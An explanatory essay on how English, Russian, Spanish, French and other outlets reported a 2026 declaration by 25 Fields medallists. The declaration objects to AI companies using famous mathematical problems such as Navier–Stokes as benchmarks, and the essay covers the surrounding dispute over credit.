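# How the Media and Mathematicians Responded to the Fields Medallists' 2026 Declaration on AI

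## What did the 25 Fields medallists declare, and what prompted it?

On 11 September 2026, Terence Tao and 24 other winners of the Fields Medal published a declaration titled *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*. They argue that AI companies harm mathematics when they use its problems as benchmarks to measure and advertise what AI models can do. Three days before the declaration, OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, had announced that its AI agents had solved one of the most famous open problems in mathematics, and a quarrel over credit was already under way. News outlets from the United States to China reported the declaration within days, and several tied it to OpenAI, although the text mentions neither the company nor the problem.

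The International Mathematical Union (IMU) awards the Fields Medal every four years to mathematicians under 40. In *25 winners of math's 'Nobel Prize' decry the AI invasion* (2026), Howlett calls it the highest prize in mathematics. It is often compared to the Nobel Prize because there is no Nobel in mathematics. The 25 initial signatories won their medals between 1978 (Pierre Deligne) and 2026 (Yu Deng), and eleven of them won in 2014 or later.

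### Mathematical problems as tests for AI

Mathematics suits companies that want to show what a model can do, because an answer is right or wrong. In December 2024 OpenAI demonstrated its o3 model on FrontierMath, a set of new, unpublished problems compiled by the research organisation Epoch AI. Fortune (2025) reported that o3 scored a little over 25%, while GPT-4 and Google's Gemini had scored less than 2%. It then emerged that OpenAI had paid for the benchmark's development and had apparently told Epoch AI to keep this secret until the day of the demonstration.

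FrontierMath's problems had known answers, but by 2026 the companies were trying their models on problems that nobody had solved. In Live Science's *'Predatory behavior'* (2026), Benjamin Skuse lists substantial contributions to dozens of problems posed by the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős among one year's results. Before another result made the front pages, OpenAI released a batch of ten from its model Astra over a single weekend, and complaints about the batch's scholarship led to the headline *OpenAI's latest math breakthroughs commit research misconduct, experts say* in Scientific American.

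### The Navier–Stokes result

The Navier–Stokes equations apply Newton's second law to fluids such as water and air. In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute put a question about them on its list of seven Millennium Prize problems, each worth $1 million. The question is whether a three-dimensional fluid that starts out moving smoothly will always do so, or whether the speed at some point in the fluid can grow to infinity in a finite time. Mathematicians call the second outcome a blowup, or singularity. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) explains that a blowup has no immediate practical consequences, because real fluids consist of molecules and cannot behave this way. A blowup would mean that the equations can stop describing the fluid.

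The institute's official formulation contains four statements, A to D. Under A and B the motion stays smooth, while under C and D it can break down and a smooth outside force may act on the fluid. OpenAI proved C and D. In its solution a fluid at rest develops a vortex that spirals inward, gets longer and thinner, and speeds up without limit while its total energy stays finite. The hard part is keeping the force smooth. The force needed to produce any given motion is the sum of the equations' terms for acceleration, momentum transfer, pressure and viscosity. In a blowup those terms become enormous, and ordinarily the force would too. OpenAI's agents found a motion in which the terms cancel so precisely that the force stays smooth.

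OpenAI gives its own timetable in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026). On 1 September its researchers heard rumours that two Millennium Prize problems had been solved, and they set a new internal model to work on all the open ones. Nearly 100 agents first settled the easier question of blowup without any outside force for the Euler equations, which describe a fluid with no viscosity. OpenAI then moved its resources to Navier–Stokes, where about 10,000 agents reached a proof on 5 September, roughly 88 hours after the first agents started. Translating the proof into Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step, took another 17 hours. Executives put the cost in the "millions of dollars", according to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026).

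The word "benchmark" is close to OpenAI's own description, though it may sound unfair for the solution of a 90-year-old problem. The company writes that it launched "an effort to evaluate" the model on the Millennium problems, and that it released the result to report on its models' progress. It does not intend to claim the prize.

### The dispute over credit

Shortly before midnight on 7 September, about twelve hours before OpenAI's announcement, Tristan Buckmaster of New York University announced that he and Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at OpenAI's competitor Anthropic, had proved blowup for the Euler equations under a smooth force. They too had relied heavily on AI models. Both teams built on work by Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, two mathematicians in Madrid who had obtained a similar blowup with a rough force by 2023.

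Buckmaster became suspicious when he learned that OpenAI's proof also used forcing, because few people worked on this approach and he had been putting his drafts into Codex, OpenAI's coding assistant. Live Science's *'Why would you ruin your career?'* (2026) sets out both sides. Buckmaster says he asked OpenAI whether it had trained the model on his sessions and got no answer. He also says that Sébastien Bubeck, who leads the company's mathematical research, pressed for Alpöge to be removed as an author of a paper. Bubeck called the allegations "false and inflammatory". OpenAI said that neither its researchers nor its agents saw the pair's work before it was public, and it recognised their priority on the forced Euler problem. But it could not rule out that de-identified data from their use of its products had helped to improve its models. Wallstreetcn's *25位菲尔兹奖得主联名愤怒，OpenAI退出赞助* (2026),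 republished from the Chinese outlet The Paper, quotes a later statement in which the company insisted that Buckmaster's Codex prompts could not have influenced the system in any way.

Nobody has shown that OpenAI used the pair's data, and Buckmaster wrote that he was not accusing anyone. But it is undisputed that OpenAI heard other people might have solved a major problem and within days had thousands of agents working on it. Tao, quoted by Live Science, concluded that mathematicians may now have reason to stop telling one another about promising lines of research.

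### The argument of the declaration

The medallists put their conclusion first. Language models have improved within months to the point where "they can solve major outstanding problems in many fields of mathematics", and the companies' push to use such problems as a benchmark damages both the science and the people in it. The goals of the two sides are "severely misaligned". In AI safety, misalignment usually means that a model pursues goals its makers did not intend. Here the diverging goals belong to two groups of people, and a perfectly obedient model would do nothing to bring them together. (Further down, the medallists use the word in yet another sense, for a mismatch between what people get out of using AI and what they wanted it for.)

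The medallists then explain that famous problems served as "landmarks and lighthouses" by which mathematicians could judge how well they understood an area of mathematics. A solution was "a certain sign of new insights and interesting methods". Other mathematicians would give talks on it, discuss it and simplify it, a long process that ideally ended in a textbook a student could read. A few ideas spread over decades or centuries until everybody used them. The medallists call students and ideas the most precious resources of the profession, and point out that a supervisor often suggests a problem chiefly to develop the student's skill.

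The medallists' central claim is that solving problems is "only a tool and proxy" for conceptual understanding, meaning knowing why a result holds and how it connects to other ideas. Such understanding is hard to measure, but the number of solved problems used to be a workable proxy because a person could hardly solve a famous problem without understanding something new. If a machine can produce the proof without anyone gaining that understanding, the proxy no longer works.

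The medallists also write that mass production of "true/false" statements "could destroy fertile ground". This is a stronger claim than the failure of a yardstick, and they do not explain how it would happen. The passage on students suggests one way: students learn by working on open problems, and they have less reason to spend five years on one once an answer exists, even if nobody has understood it.

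This step also has the least evidence behind it. The medallists cite no field that has dried up and no students who have left, and they write "may" and "could". The events of that week offer mixed evidence. OpenAI published a written proof and an explanation of the vortex alongside the computer-checked version, so mathematicians have something to study, and Charles Fefferman, who wrote the Clay Institute's description of the problem, told Quanta Magazine that he was "thrilled". But Buckmaster and Alpöge, who had meant to make their machine-written proof readable before releasing it, moved the release forward when word of their progress reached OpenAI. Buckmaster apologised that one of their three papers "can only be described as AI slop".

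The medallists also complain that companies often rush to announce solutions, leaving no time to write them up properly, isolate the new methods or cite earlier work. They say this raises "severe attribution and plagiarism questions". The Navier–Stokes case is a good example, because OpenAI's announcement does not name Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa, whom Fefferman called the heroes of the story.

Finally, the medallists argue that an idea from an AI system still needs mathematicians who are willing to develop it and make it part of accepted knowledge. Without them, the idea "would never become fully alive", and the chain by which mathematicians pass on their subject would break. This gives mathematicians some leverage, since they could refuse, but the medallists do not threaten to. Instead, they extend the argument to other professions. Years of training have always produced both a finished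 product and a person who can ask new questions, and AI now delivers the product without the person. On this view, mathematics is an early case of what scientific and creative work in general may face.

### What it concedes and what it leaves out

The medallists accept nearly everything the companies claim about AI's abilities, including that models can solve major problems. They write that AI could enhance and accelerate "genuine mathematical study and understanding". They expect their profession to adapt, and they do not oppose AI as such. They think whether the outcome is good or destructive will depend largely on "the humans in control of this new technology".

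The medallists name no company, model or particular result, and they propose no specific rule, such as a moratorium, a boycott, a disclosure requirement or a law. The declaration ends by saying that the issues "must be addressed urgently" by mathematicians, the companies and society at large. Not naming OpenAI is defensible, since the practice is older than the Navier–Stokes result and more than one company engages in it. The lack of any request is harder to defend, because the medallists insist on urgency but don't tell a company that wants to comply what to do.

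### How the medallists released it

Tao posted the text on his blog with a short introduction, in which he wrote that the declaration had grown out of discussions among the medallists "over the last week". He said that the situation was, unfortunately, too urgent to allow time for a more consultative process. The text also appeared on its own page, mathandai.org, where others could sign it, and Le Monde published a French version the same day.

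The medallists' declaration does not name OpenAI, but an Economist article published at the same time named the company in its headline. Hindustan Times' *Top mathematicians are outraged by OpenAI's methods* (2026) repeated that headline a day later, over a standfirst that counted 24 winners instead of 25. Tao, one of the medallists, linked to the Economist article from his blog, and on Mastodon he described it as "announcing the declaration" (Tao, 2026).

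The Navier–Stokes result's role in prompting the declaration is less clear than the dates suggest. It probably influenced the timing more than the content. Taken literally, "the last week" puts the first discussions around 4 September, when rumours were circulating but OpenAI had announced nothing. The declaration itself refers to "recent months". Konstantin Kakaes reports in Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* (2026) that one of the 25, Hugo Duminil-Copin, had published a critique of AI on 30 August, and he lists several angrier essays by young mathematicians from July and August. Howlett adds that a new Association for Human Mathematics, launched in the same week, had been in preparation before the news broke.

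### The Leiden Declaration

Mathematicians had already issued one statement on AI that year. The *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics*, published on 2 June 2026, grew out of a September 2025 workshop in the Netherlands attended by around 60 researchers and policymakers. Rodrigo Ochigame, an anthropologist at Leiden University who co-organised the workshop, told Scientific American (*Mathematicians sign declaration to rein in AI use*, 2026) that the drafting was "a long, arduous process". According to Leiden University (2026), Ochigame said the group had worked for several months and reached consensus on the main points. The IMU endorsed the declaration.

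The resulting 11-page document sets out the values of mathematical research, how AI threatens each of them, and what to do about it. Its recommendations include disclosing the use of AI, peer review for all papers, public funding to narrow the gap between universities and companies, and regulation of the AI industry. According to the University of Edinburgh's summary, it also asks commercial users of AI to meet the standards expected of academic research. The document already contains much of the medallists' case, including the worries about attribution and the sympathy with other creative professions. Scientific American also reports the concern that companies may choose benchmark questions that show off their models but matter little to mathematics.

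The Leiden Declaration first addresses mathematicians, who "have a choice about whether and how to adopt artificial intelligence", and records enthusiasm and indifference among them as well as concern. The medallists' declaration begins by accusing the companies. Kakaes calls the earlier text "measured" and the later one a "polemic", and reports that the later one gathered more names in a few days than the Leiden Declaration had in over three months. "Polemic" suits the first paragraph of the medallists' declaration better than the rest, which mostly describes how mathematics works. Tao signed both texts, and Peter Scholze, another of the 25, had praised the Leiden text as "a wonderful declaration", so the two did not come from opposing camps.

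Even the slower document, the Leiden text, could easily be taken for a reply to OpenAI, which had announced two weeks earlier that a model had disproved a central conjecture in geometry. Michael Harris, in Silicon Reckoner's *"there's this like massive exogenous force" haunting mathematics* (2026), objects that its authors had been discussing the release date for over a month and had no advance notice of the announcement.

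### The declaration as a frame

*Framing* (Entman, 1993) provides a set of questions that media researchers still use and that can help compare how journalists presented the medallists' text. Entman says that to frame something is to select some aspects of it and make them more noticeable, meaningful or memorable. This can serve to define a problem, identify its cause, pass a moral judgement and recommend a remedy. His example is American reporting on foreign civil wars during the cold war, which presented the war as the problem, communist rebels as its cause, their atheistic aggression as wrong, and American support for the other side as the remedy.

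Wording alone can change what people choose. Entman recounts an experiment by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky about a disease expected to kill 600 people. 72% of subjects preferred a programme that would save 200 people for certain to a gamble with the same average outcome. When the experimenters described the same programme as one under which 400 people would die, 22% chose it. Entman cautions that what a frame leaves out can matter as much as what it includes, and that the presence of a frame in a text does not guarantee that readers adopt it. A comparison of articles can therefore show what journalists presented to readers, but not how readers interpreted it.

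The medallists answer the four questions in very unequal detail. They see the problem as the separation of answers from understanding, which harms students, attribution and the passing on of ideas. They attribute it to the companies' push to use mathematical problems as a benchmark, and ultimately to the decisions of the people in charge, not to AI as a technology. They express moral judgement through words such as "detrimental" and "plagiarism", and through the contrast with a community that nurtures its students and ideas "with great care". The only remedy they offer is a demand that three groups act soon.

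Entman notes that a single sentence can do several of these jobs at once. The Economist's seven-word headline alters the frame by making OpenAI the cause, changing the problem from a benchmark to a company's "methods", and replacing a judgement about diverging goals with outrage. It offers no remedy either.

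## How did English-language news outlets report it?

The Economist blamed OpenAI in its headline. Two American magazines reported the declaration within the following week, but Scientific American's headline was about an "AI invasion" and Quanta Magazine's was about AI companies in general. TechCrunch, an American technology site, probably ran a fourth report. *Ворожнеча OpenAI з математиками загострюється* (Сизов, 2026), whose title means roughly "OpenAI's feud with mathematicians escalates", appears to be a Ukrainian translation of it. Its picture comes from TechCrunch's website, and one of its links leads to an earlier TechCrunch story. All four publications are aimed at readers interested in science, technology or business, and four articles cannot represent the English-language press as a whole.

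| Date (2026) | Outlet | Headline | Cause of the harm | What suffers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11 September | The Economist | Top mathematicians are outraged by OpenAI's methods | OpenAI (headline) | Nothing specified in the headline |
| 14 September | Scientific American (Howlett) | 25 winners of math's 'Nobel Prize' decry the AI invasion of their discipline | AI companies racing to solve the best-known problems | The human culture of mathematics |
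| 14 September | InternetUA, probably after TechCrunch (Сизов) | OpenAI's feud with mathematicians escalates (translated) | AI laboratories trying to outdo one another, above all OpenAI | Mathematicians' intellectual work, credit and open research |
| 17 September | Quanta Magazine | Fields medalists denounce AI companies | AI companies | Mathematics and the mathematical community |

### Whom the headlines blame

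Quanta's headline fits the declaration best. The medallists complain of a "push by AI companies", and "denounce AI companies" likewise blames the companies and refers to more than one. "Denounce" is strong but fair, because the medallists call that push detrimental and also raise the question of plagiarism. The picture is not relevant, because it is the illustration for Konstantin Kakaes's weekly column on mathematics and AI, where the item appeared.

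Scientific American's headline presents AI itself as the invader, although the medallists write that AI could enhance the study of mathematics. The stock cartoon used with the article gives the same impression, showing a small human figure straining to stop a huge blue boot from coming down. Howlett continues the military language in his first sentence, where mathematicians are "pushing back" against an "incursion". But he blames the tech industry for the incursion, as does the line under the headline, so the article makes clear that the quarrel is with companies.

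The Economist's headline has the least support in the declaration, but the magazine's writers may have known more than the declaration contains. Tao (2026) linked to the article on Mastodon about twelve minutes after posting the declaration on his blog, so the magazine must have prepared it beforehand, probably with help from some of the medallists. Tao did not object to the headline. "Outraged by OpenAI's methods" may well accurately describe what medallists told the magazine, even though they chose not to write it in the declaration.

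Because the Economist's headline names only one company, readers would not suspect that the medallists' complaint about using famous problems as benchmarks could also apply to work done with another company's model. In July, Levent Alpöge used a model from Anthropic to disprove the Jacobian conjecture, an old claim about when polynomial functions can be reversed, according to Smithsonian Magazine's account of the Navier–Stokes dispute.

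A report, probably from TechCrunch, narrows the story further. It is illustrated with OpenAI's logo, and after one paragraph on the declaration it covers Tristan Buckmaster's accusations against the company, then OpenAI's withdrawal of its sponsorship from a mathematics event at the California Institute of Technology. This order makes the declaration look like one more episode in a feud. Many readers would have wanted this background, which the medallists had not supplied. But the problem the medallists describe would remain even if the feud ended with an apology and a corrected list of authors.

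Two economists published commentaries on 12 September with titles that were less faithful to the declaration than any of the news reports. *The mathematicians rebel against AI* (Cowen, 2026) presents AI itself as the enemy. *The Mathematicians are struggling* (Gans, 2026) has the subtitle "They don't know how to feel about AI", which presents a complaint about what companies do as a report on mathematicians' emotions, although the medallists seem to know quite well how they feel.

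### What the reporters quoted and left out

Kakaes quotes only the declaration's harshest passage, two sentences that call the companies' push "detrimental" and the goals of the two sides "severely misaligned". Howlett's longest quotation comes from a much gentler part, where the medallists describe their community as "a miniature version of humanity" whose members take many approaches but share core values. Both quotations are accurate, but they would give readers very different ideas of the declaration's tone.

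Howlett's paraphrase also weakens the central argument. He has the medallists saying that the goal of mathematics is "not only to solve problems" but to advance human understanding, whereas they call solving problems "only a tool and proxy" for understanding. His version implies that a machine that solves a famous problem has achieved half of what mathematicians want, while the medallists' wording implies that it has achieved none of it until somebody understands something new.

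Howlett also changes what the medallists warn about. They fear the mass production of "true/false" statements, but he writes of the "mass production" of AI-generated proofs. Unlike a bare true/false verdict, a proof may contain a method that others can extract and use, and the medallists want mathematicians to have time for that work. Howlett's wording makes them look hostile to the proofs themselves.

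Neither reporter mentions the medallists' main concession, that AI could help mathematics, or quotes their sentence saying that the outcome depends largely on the people who control AI. Cowen quotes that sentence to disagree with it, in a piece whose title refers to a rebellion against AI. Kakaes partly makes up for the omission by reporting that many mathematicians, perhaps most, are coming to rely on the leading AI models in their research, and that a total boycott seems unlikely. The only comparable balance in Scientific American is a remark that Tao used to be optimistic.

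Howlett and Kakaes also order the events differently. Howlett brings up the Navier–Stokes result in his second paragraph and writes that the declaration "closed out what was perhaps the most consequential week in math's history", which makes the declaration look like a reaction to a single shock. Kakaes starts a year earlier, at the workshop in Leiden, and describes a summer in which opinion hardened. In late July Kirwin Hampshire, a graduate student at the University of Victoria, called the Leiden Declaration a "well-muffled scream". Days later Tasmin Chu, a graduate student at Caltech, proposed a boycott of AI for proving new theorems, and Max Weinreich of Baruch College in New York then argued for "total opposition" to AI in mathematics. Kakaes thinks these younger and less established people prepared the ground for the medallists.

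His chronology fits the declaration better because the medallists describe a change over months, but it doesn't quite fit his own description of the text as a "polemic". The medallists are moderate compared with Chu and Weinreich.

Сизов's article contains a more serious error. It quotes the medallists' complaint about rushed announcements, inserts its own claim that OpenAI's proof remains unverified, and then resumes the quotation with the sentence about attribution and plagiarism. A hasty reader will think that the medallists wrote all of it and were accusing OpenAI of plagiarism. The medallists wrote nothing about OpenAI's proof, which a computer had checked line by line before the company announced it. The article also calls the letter a result of the Leiden Declaration, whereas Tao traces the text to discussions among the medallists. The article's wording may be a clumsy translation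 of an English sentence meaning that the letter came after the declaration.

English-language outlets said almost nothing about the largest change in the story since June, when mathematicians made news by telling governments not to believe AI companies. On 2 June the news agency AFP reported the Leiden Declaration, and the Malaysian newspaper The Star ran the report under the headline *Mathematicians say 'don't believe hype' on AI capabilities*. The drafters warned that developers had "a strong commercial incentive" to overstate what their products could do, and that publicity about particular mathematical tasks could mislead people about a model's general reasoning. Michael Harris of Columbia University, one of the drafters, told AFP that the main laboratories were in "a competition to the death" for investors' money. The September declaration came from 25 of the most eminent mathematicians,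 who agreed with the companies about what the models can do but objected to how the companies use them.

Kakaes comes closest to noticing this when he writes that AI's successes over the summer had turned the Leiden Declaration's potential concerns into actual ones. That is true of attribution and the pace of publication, but each success made the warning about hype less convincing, at least for mathematics.

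### Terence Tao's change of view

Both American magazines told the story partly through Terence Tao. He had long been the best-known optimist about AI among mathematicians, so his signature was news. In *Two dire warnings, one from Terence Tao*, the AI critic Gary Marcus (2026) cites an autumn 2024 interview in The Atlantic, when Tao was sceptical of OpenAI's new o1 model but hopeful about a future in which humans and machines would coexist. Tao later worked with Google's AI laboratory, DeepMind, and organised a workshop, with money from OpenAI, on using AI to speed up mathematics and theoretical physics. In late May 2026, OpenAI released a promotional video in which he praised what its products could do for research.

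Harris criticised the video a week later, in the same AFP report. He called Tao "a very generous person" who gives mathematics an enormous amount, but thought it unhealthy to keep turning to him "as if that person is the voice through which mathematics speaks". This criticises the people who keep turning to Tao at least as much as Tao himself, and it also applies to the September coverage. Howlett names no other medallist among the 25. Kakaes names only one, Hugo Duminil-Copin, and writes that Tao "in many ways embodies" the evolution of the whole mathematical community. But the reporters had a reason to single Tao out. He has worked with the companies, so his signature is stronger evidence that something has changed than one from a mathematician who always kept away from them.

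On 24 July, Tao gave a lecture called "Mathematics in the Age of AI" at the International Congress of Mathematicians in Philadelphia. Howlett, in *Mathematicians confront the AI apocalypse*, found it more foreboding in tone than anything Tao had previously said about AI. Tao told the audience that AI's rapid rise had created "a crisis in our mathematical values and practices" and called the situation "a very confusing mess". He advised stepping back to ask why people do mathematics at all. Simons Foundation's *Fields Medalist Terence Tao on Artificial Intelligence and Why We Do Math* (2026) also presents the lecture as a call to ask philosophical questions about the field's goals and values.

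He gave New Scientist a similar warning before the declaration. The magazine reported his view that mathematicians faced their worst peril in more than a century and should together reimagine what it means to be a mathematician, according to excerpts in Math Scholar's *Mathematicians address artificial intelligence*. He added that they did not have to passively accept changes from outside. Smithsonian Magazine reports that after the Navier–Stokes announcement he told Cade Metz of The New York Times that questions like this one "are lighthouses" that attract the efforts of human scientists. The medallists use the same image in their declaration.

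On 9 September, two days before the declaration, Tao wrote a long comment on his blog about his dealings with the industry. Howlett and Kakaes quote different parts of it. Howlett quotes Tao's phrase for the OpenAI video, "that infamous advertisement", and reports that Tao looked back on it with conflicted emotions. He also includes Tao's complaint that companies were racing to build powerful autonomous systems "regardless of their actual value to society". Kakaes quotes Tao as writing "I do not regret my past efforts" to raise awareness of AI's potential, engage with industry and promote a sustainable use of these tools. Both include Tao's judgement that the situation had deteriorated markedly.

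Howlett then writes that Tao "is not the only mathematical eminence with a rather sudden change of heart". Howlett's own feature, published four days earlier, had opened with the July lecture, so "sudden" is wrong. "Change of heart" is about half right. Tao's opinion of the companies had clearly worsened, and he called his own appearance in an advertisement "infamous". But the phrase also suggests that he had come to see his earlier work as a mistake, and he had written the opposite in the comment Howlett quotes. As Tao tells it, the companies changed course and he responded. He may be judging his former self too generously, since critics like Harris had described the commercial pressure on the laboratories back in June. Howlett's readers needed to see Tao's sentence about regret to judge for themselves.

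Howlett presents even less evidence for the rest of his claim. His other example is the founders of the Association for Human Mathematics, but he gives no sign that they had ever been enthusiastic about AI. Kakaes offers a different explanation for at least part of the apparent turn. When he interviewed dozens of mathematicians the previous winter and spring, more than one praised AI on the record and then asked him not to quote them on its drawbacks. Some of what looked like a change of mind in September may have been people saying openly what they already thought. If so, earlier articles made mathematicians look happier about AI than they were, through no fault of the reporters.

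Tao's collaborations with the AI industry continued to matter after the declaration. On 16 September he published a guest post on his blog by Ben Green, an Oxford mathematician. *Open letter from Fellows of the Royal Society on AI existential risk* (Green, 2026) announced that 42 mathematicians in Britain's national academy of sciences had written to its president about the speed of AI development and the danger it might pose to humanity. In a note above the post, Tao wrote that he supported the letter but that his collaborations had made him ineligible to sign it. The medallists had applied no such rule to their declaration five days earlier. Green's group was stricter because it wanted to answer the suspicion that talk of existential risk is hype from people with an interest in the industry.

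### A quarrel in one field or a warning to others

The medallists claim that their problems are "part of broader alignment issues" which affect other scientific and creative professions and "the whole of society". Of the two American magazines, only Scientific American reported this claim. Howlett ends his report with the medallists' sentence, after writing that people should see events in mathematics as a test case and not as "some siloed conflict that the rest of us can ignore". He had made a similar argument before the declaration existed, in his feature of 10 September, where he wrote that Tao's advice was not just for mathematicians. He also quoted Andrew Sutherland of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, who thinks that mathematicians "may be the canary in the coal mine" for many other professions.

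Kakaes omits the claim, which is the part of the declaration that concerns people outside mathematics, and covers who signed what, who called for a boycott, and how researchers work. That suits a column for readers who follow the field. The Economist's headline is narrower still, mentioning one profession and one company. Сизов falls in between. Most of the article is about OpenAI, but it compares mathematics with software engineering, where AI tools are also changing how people work and practitioners now look for value in what surrounds the finished product.

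Howlett ends with the wider claim without testing it, though his own feature contains a reason for caution. He writes that AI companies have made mathematics a top priority because they believe its "objective" truth will persuade investors that they are on the way to superintelligence. If so, mathematics is under pressure first because its answers are so easy to check. Most professions are different, since Lean cannot check a historian's argument or a doctor's bedside judgement. Programmers are more like mathematicians, because they can also test much of what a machine produces and they learned their trade by doing tasks that a machine can now do.

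## How did Russian, French, Italian and Spanish-language media report it?

Howlett's headline in Scientific American presented AI as the invader, but his article blamed the tech industry, as the declaration had. Russia's state news agency blamed AI in both its headline and its first sentence, and attributed that claim to the medallists. Newspapers in Paraguay and Mexico also blamed AI in their headlines. Most of the outlets that shifted the blame to AI corrected this later in the article.

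### Three Russian reports

РИА Новости (RIA Novosti) published *Ведущие математики мира написали открытое письмо об опасности ИИ* (2026) ("The world's leading mathematicians have written an open letter on the danger of AI") at 08:39 on Saturday 12 September. In a second headline on the same page, the agency calls AI dangerous for science. Its first sentence reports the medallists as stating that AI "наносит вред" (does harm) to mathematics and its community. The medallists actually called "the push by AI companies to solve mathematical problems as a benchmark" detrimental to both.

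The article's next paragraph corrects this mistake by quoting the medallists' sentence about the companies. Later, the writer explains that solving problems is only a tool, which may work against its purpose if "разработчики ИИ" (AI developers) forget this. The medallists don't specify who might forget, but they probably had mathematicians like themselves in mind too, since they list mathematicians first among the people who must act. The article leaves out their view that AI could help.

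Life.ru's *Группа из 25 лауреатов Филдсовской премии выпустила обращение о вреде ИИ* ("A group of 25 Fields laureates has issued an appeal on the harm of AI", 2026) followed an hour later. Its opening sentence is much better than its title because it attributes the harm to "использование математических задач для проверки возможностей" of AI, the use of mathematical problems to test what it can do. The writer softens the verdict from "is detrimental" to "может нанести вред" (may do harm). The article also says OpenAI reported working on a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, but the company had published a proof four days earlier.

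Life.ru's report is probably not independent. Its main quotation matches the agency's Russian word for word apart from one abbreviation, and so does a sentence in which Tristan Buckmaster says he cannot rule out that OpenAI used his work. Two people translating the declaration separately are unlikely to have made all the same choices. Either Life.ru reworked the agency's report without crediting it, or both drew on a third report. Life.ru did, however, summarise the quotation more accurately than the agency.

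Antonina Chertash wrote the fullest of the three, Lenta.ru's *25 ученых-математиков подписали открытое письмо об опасности искусственного интеллекта* (2026). The headline is again about an open letter on "the danger of artificial intelligence". Her first sentence combines the two versions by saying that the medallists warn of AI's danger to mathematics, "stating" that the goals of AI companies and scientists seriously diverge. She also mentions other professions, the lack of time to isolate new methods, and plagiarism. Like the medallists, she doesn't name OpenAI.

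Chertash also includes the concession about AI's usefulness, but she changes its second half. She writes that the consequences will depend "только от людей и их принципов" (only on people and their principles). The medallists wrote that the consequences would depend "in large part" on "the humans in control of this new technology". Her wording extends the responsibility from those who control AI to people in general.

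None of the three reports names a signatory, although Tao's list of the 25 includes four Russian-born medallists: Efim Zelmanov, Maxim Kontsevich, Andrei Okounkov and Stanislav Smirnov. All three reports link to the page that names them, and news editors usually look first for a national angle. Haste alone may explain the omission, since these are short items published on a Saturday, but the agency and Life.ru did mention Buckmaster, who is not one of the 25.

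The sites also placed the declaration among stories about AI as a menace. РИА Новости linked mid-article to a report on terrorists experimenting with AI, and Life.ru linked to one about American defences against an AI uprising. Software may choose such links, but Lenta.ru's article itself ends by quoting Alexander Dvoryansky, a cybersecurity expert who had been commenting on emergency switches for dangerous models. He maintained that AI is entirely under human control and rests on a principle of doing people no harm. This doesn't answer the medallists, who complained about the people who control AI and never claimed that it was out of control.

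The medallists' wording made the misreading easier than necessary. Their title refers to a misalignment "of AI", although the text is about the goals of companies, and they warn of "a general threat to intellectual work". A hurried journalist could write "the danger of AI" in good faith.

### Agency copy in Spanish

Two news agencies, Spain's EFE and France's AFP, covered the declaration on the day it came out. In Paraguay, ABC Color published EFE's report as *Élite matemática mundial alerta choque entre la IA y los objetivos* (2026). The headline describes a clash between AI and the goals of "this exact science", but the first sentence describes a clash between the goals of "las empresas de inteligencia artificial" (AI companies) and those of mathematicians. Vanguardia's *Alertan 25 ganadores de la Medalla Fields* (2026), published in Mexico a day later, has nearly the same first sentence,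 and its headline has the same fault, describing a "choque entre la IA y los objetivos de las matemáticas" (clash between AI and the goals of mathematics).

Vanguardia's headline left out the word "companies", which changed who was at fault, but the line underneath corrected this. There the newspaper reported that the medallists think it harmful that AI companies turn problem-solving into "una competición para medir sus modelos" (a competition to measure their models), a phrase that is clearer to a general reader than "benchmark".

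Ensegundos.do in the Dominican Republic ran AFP's report as *Reconocidos matemáticos advierten sobre el «efecto destructivo» de la IA* (2026). Estado de Minas in Brazil ran the agency's Portuguese version as *Matemáticos alertam para 'efeito destrutivo' da IA em sua disciplina* (2026). Both headlines say mathematicians are warning of AI's "destructive effect", so the wording almost certainly came from the agency. The medallists used that phrase for one of two possible outcomes. The first sentence in Ensegundos.do qualifies the claim with the word "posible", and the first quotation after that is the medallists' concession that AI could enhance the study of mathematics, which Howlett and Kakaes had both omitted.

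But AFP left out the declaration's argument. It told readers in the Dominican Republic that the goals of companies and mathematicians are "gravemente desalineados" (gravely misaligned), but not what those goals are. It didn't mention benchmarks, conceptual understanding, students or missing citations. A reader could reasonably conclude that mathematicians are worried about their jobs. AFP also reported that OpenAI had solved an equation more than a century old, when it had answered a question about the equation.

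RT en Español's *Dura advertencia de comunidad matemática sobre IA* (2026) is far more complete. RT is Russia's state broadcaster, so state ownership does not explain the poor summary by РИА Новости. RT's journalists worked from the declaration itself and translated long passages, including those on fertile ground, rushed announcements and plagiarism. They put the concession directly under the headline. The headline exaggerates by calling the 25 authors "the mathematical community". The article also presents the declaration as a response to the controversy over OpenAI's announcement, which is plausible, but the medallists did not say so.

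The links and promotion in RT's article undo some of this care. Links inside the medallists' sentences lead to stories about a "technological oligarchy" and AI as a black box, both connected with the American commentator Tucker Carlson. A promotion for an engineer's warning that "we can't simply unplug it" appears between two paragraphs.

*Matemáticos de élite lanzan preocupante alerta sobre la IA* (2026), published by the Colombian magazine Semana five days after the declaration, has the most alarming headline of the Spanish-language group. Semana writes that AI "could represent a threat" and quotes the mathematicians as warning that "hay un riesgo real" (there is a real risk). The declaration contains no such phrase. The words may come from an interview with one of the signatories, but a reader would assume they came from the declaration. The magazine also lists three things that AI could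 affect: the development of ideas, the training of researchers and scientific authorship. This list summarizes the harms well and gives readers more of the argument than AFP's whole report.

Neither RT's article nor AFP's report in Ensegundos.do contains any interviews. RT did more work than an outlet printing agency copy, because it selected and translated its own quotations, but it did no reporting beyond the declaration. None of the 25 medallists comes from a Spanish-speaking country, so getting a local view would have meant contacting a university. The two articles are no guide to coverage by newspapers in Spain, where editors had a larger mathematical community nearby to consult.

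### The declaration itself in French and Italian

Le Monde printed the French version of the declaration in its opinion section, so its editors had to add only a headline. The headline, as preserved in the link on Tao's blog, translates as "The warning of 25 Fields medallists: the goals of AI companies and those of the mathematical community diverge profoundly". Unlike the Spanish and Russian headlines, it mentions both groups whose goals conflict. It leaves out benchmarks but makes clear whom the medallists are criticising.

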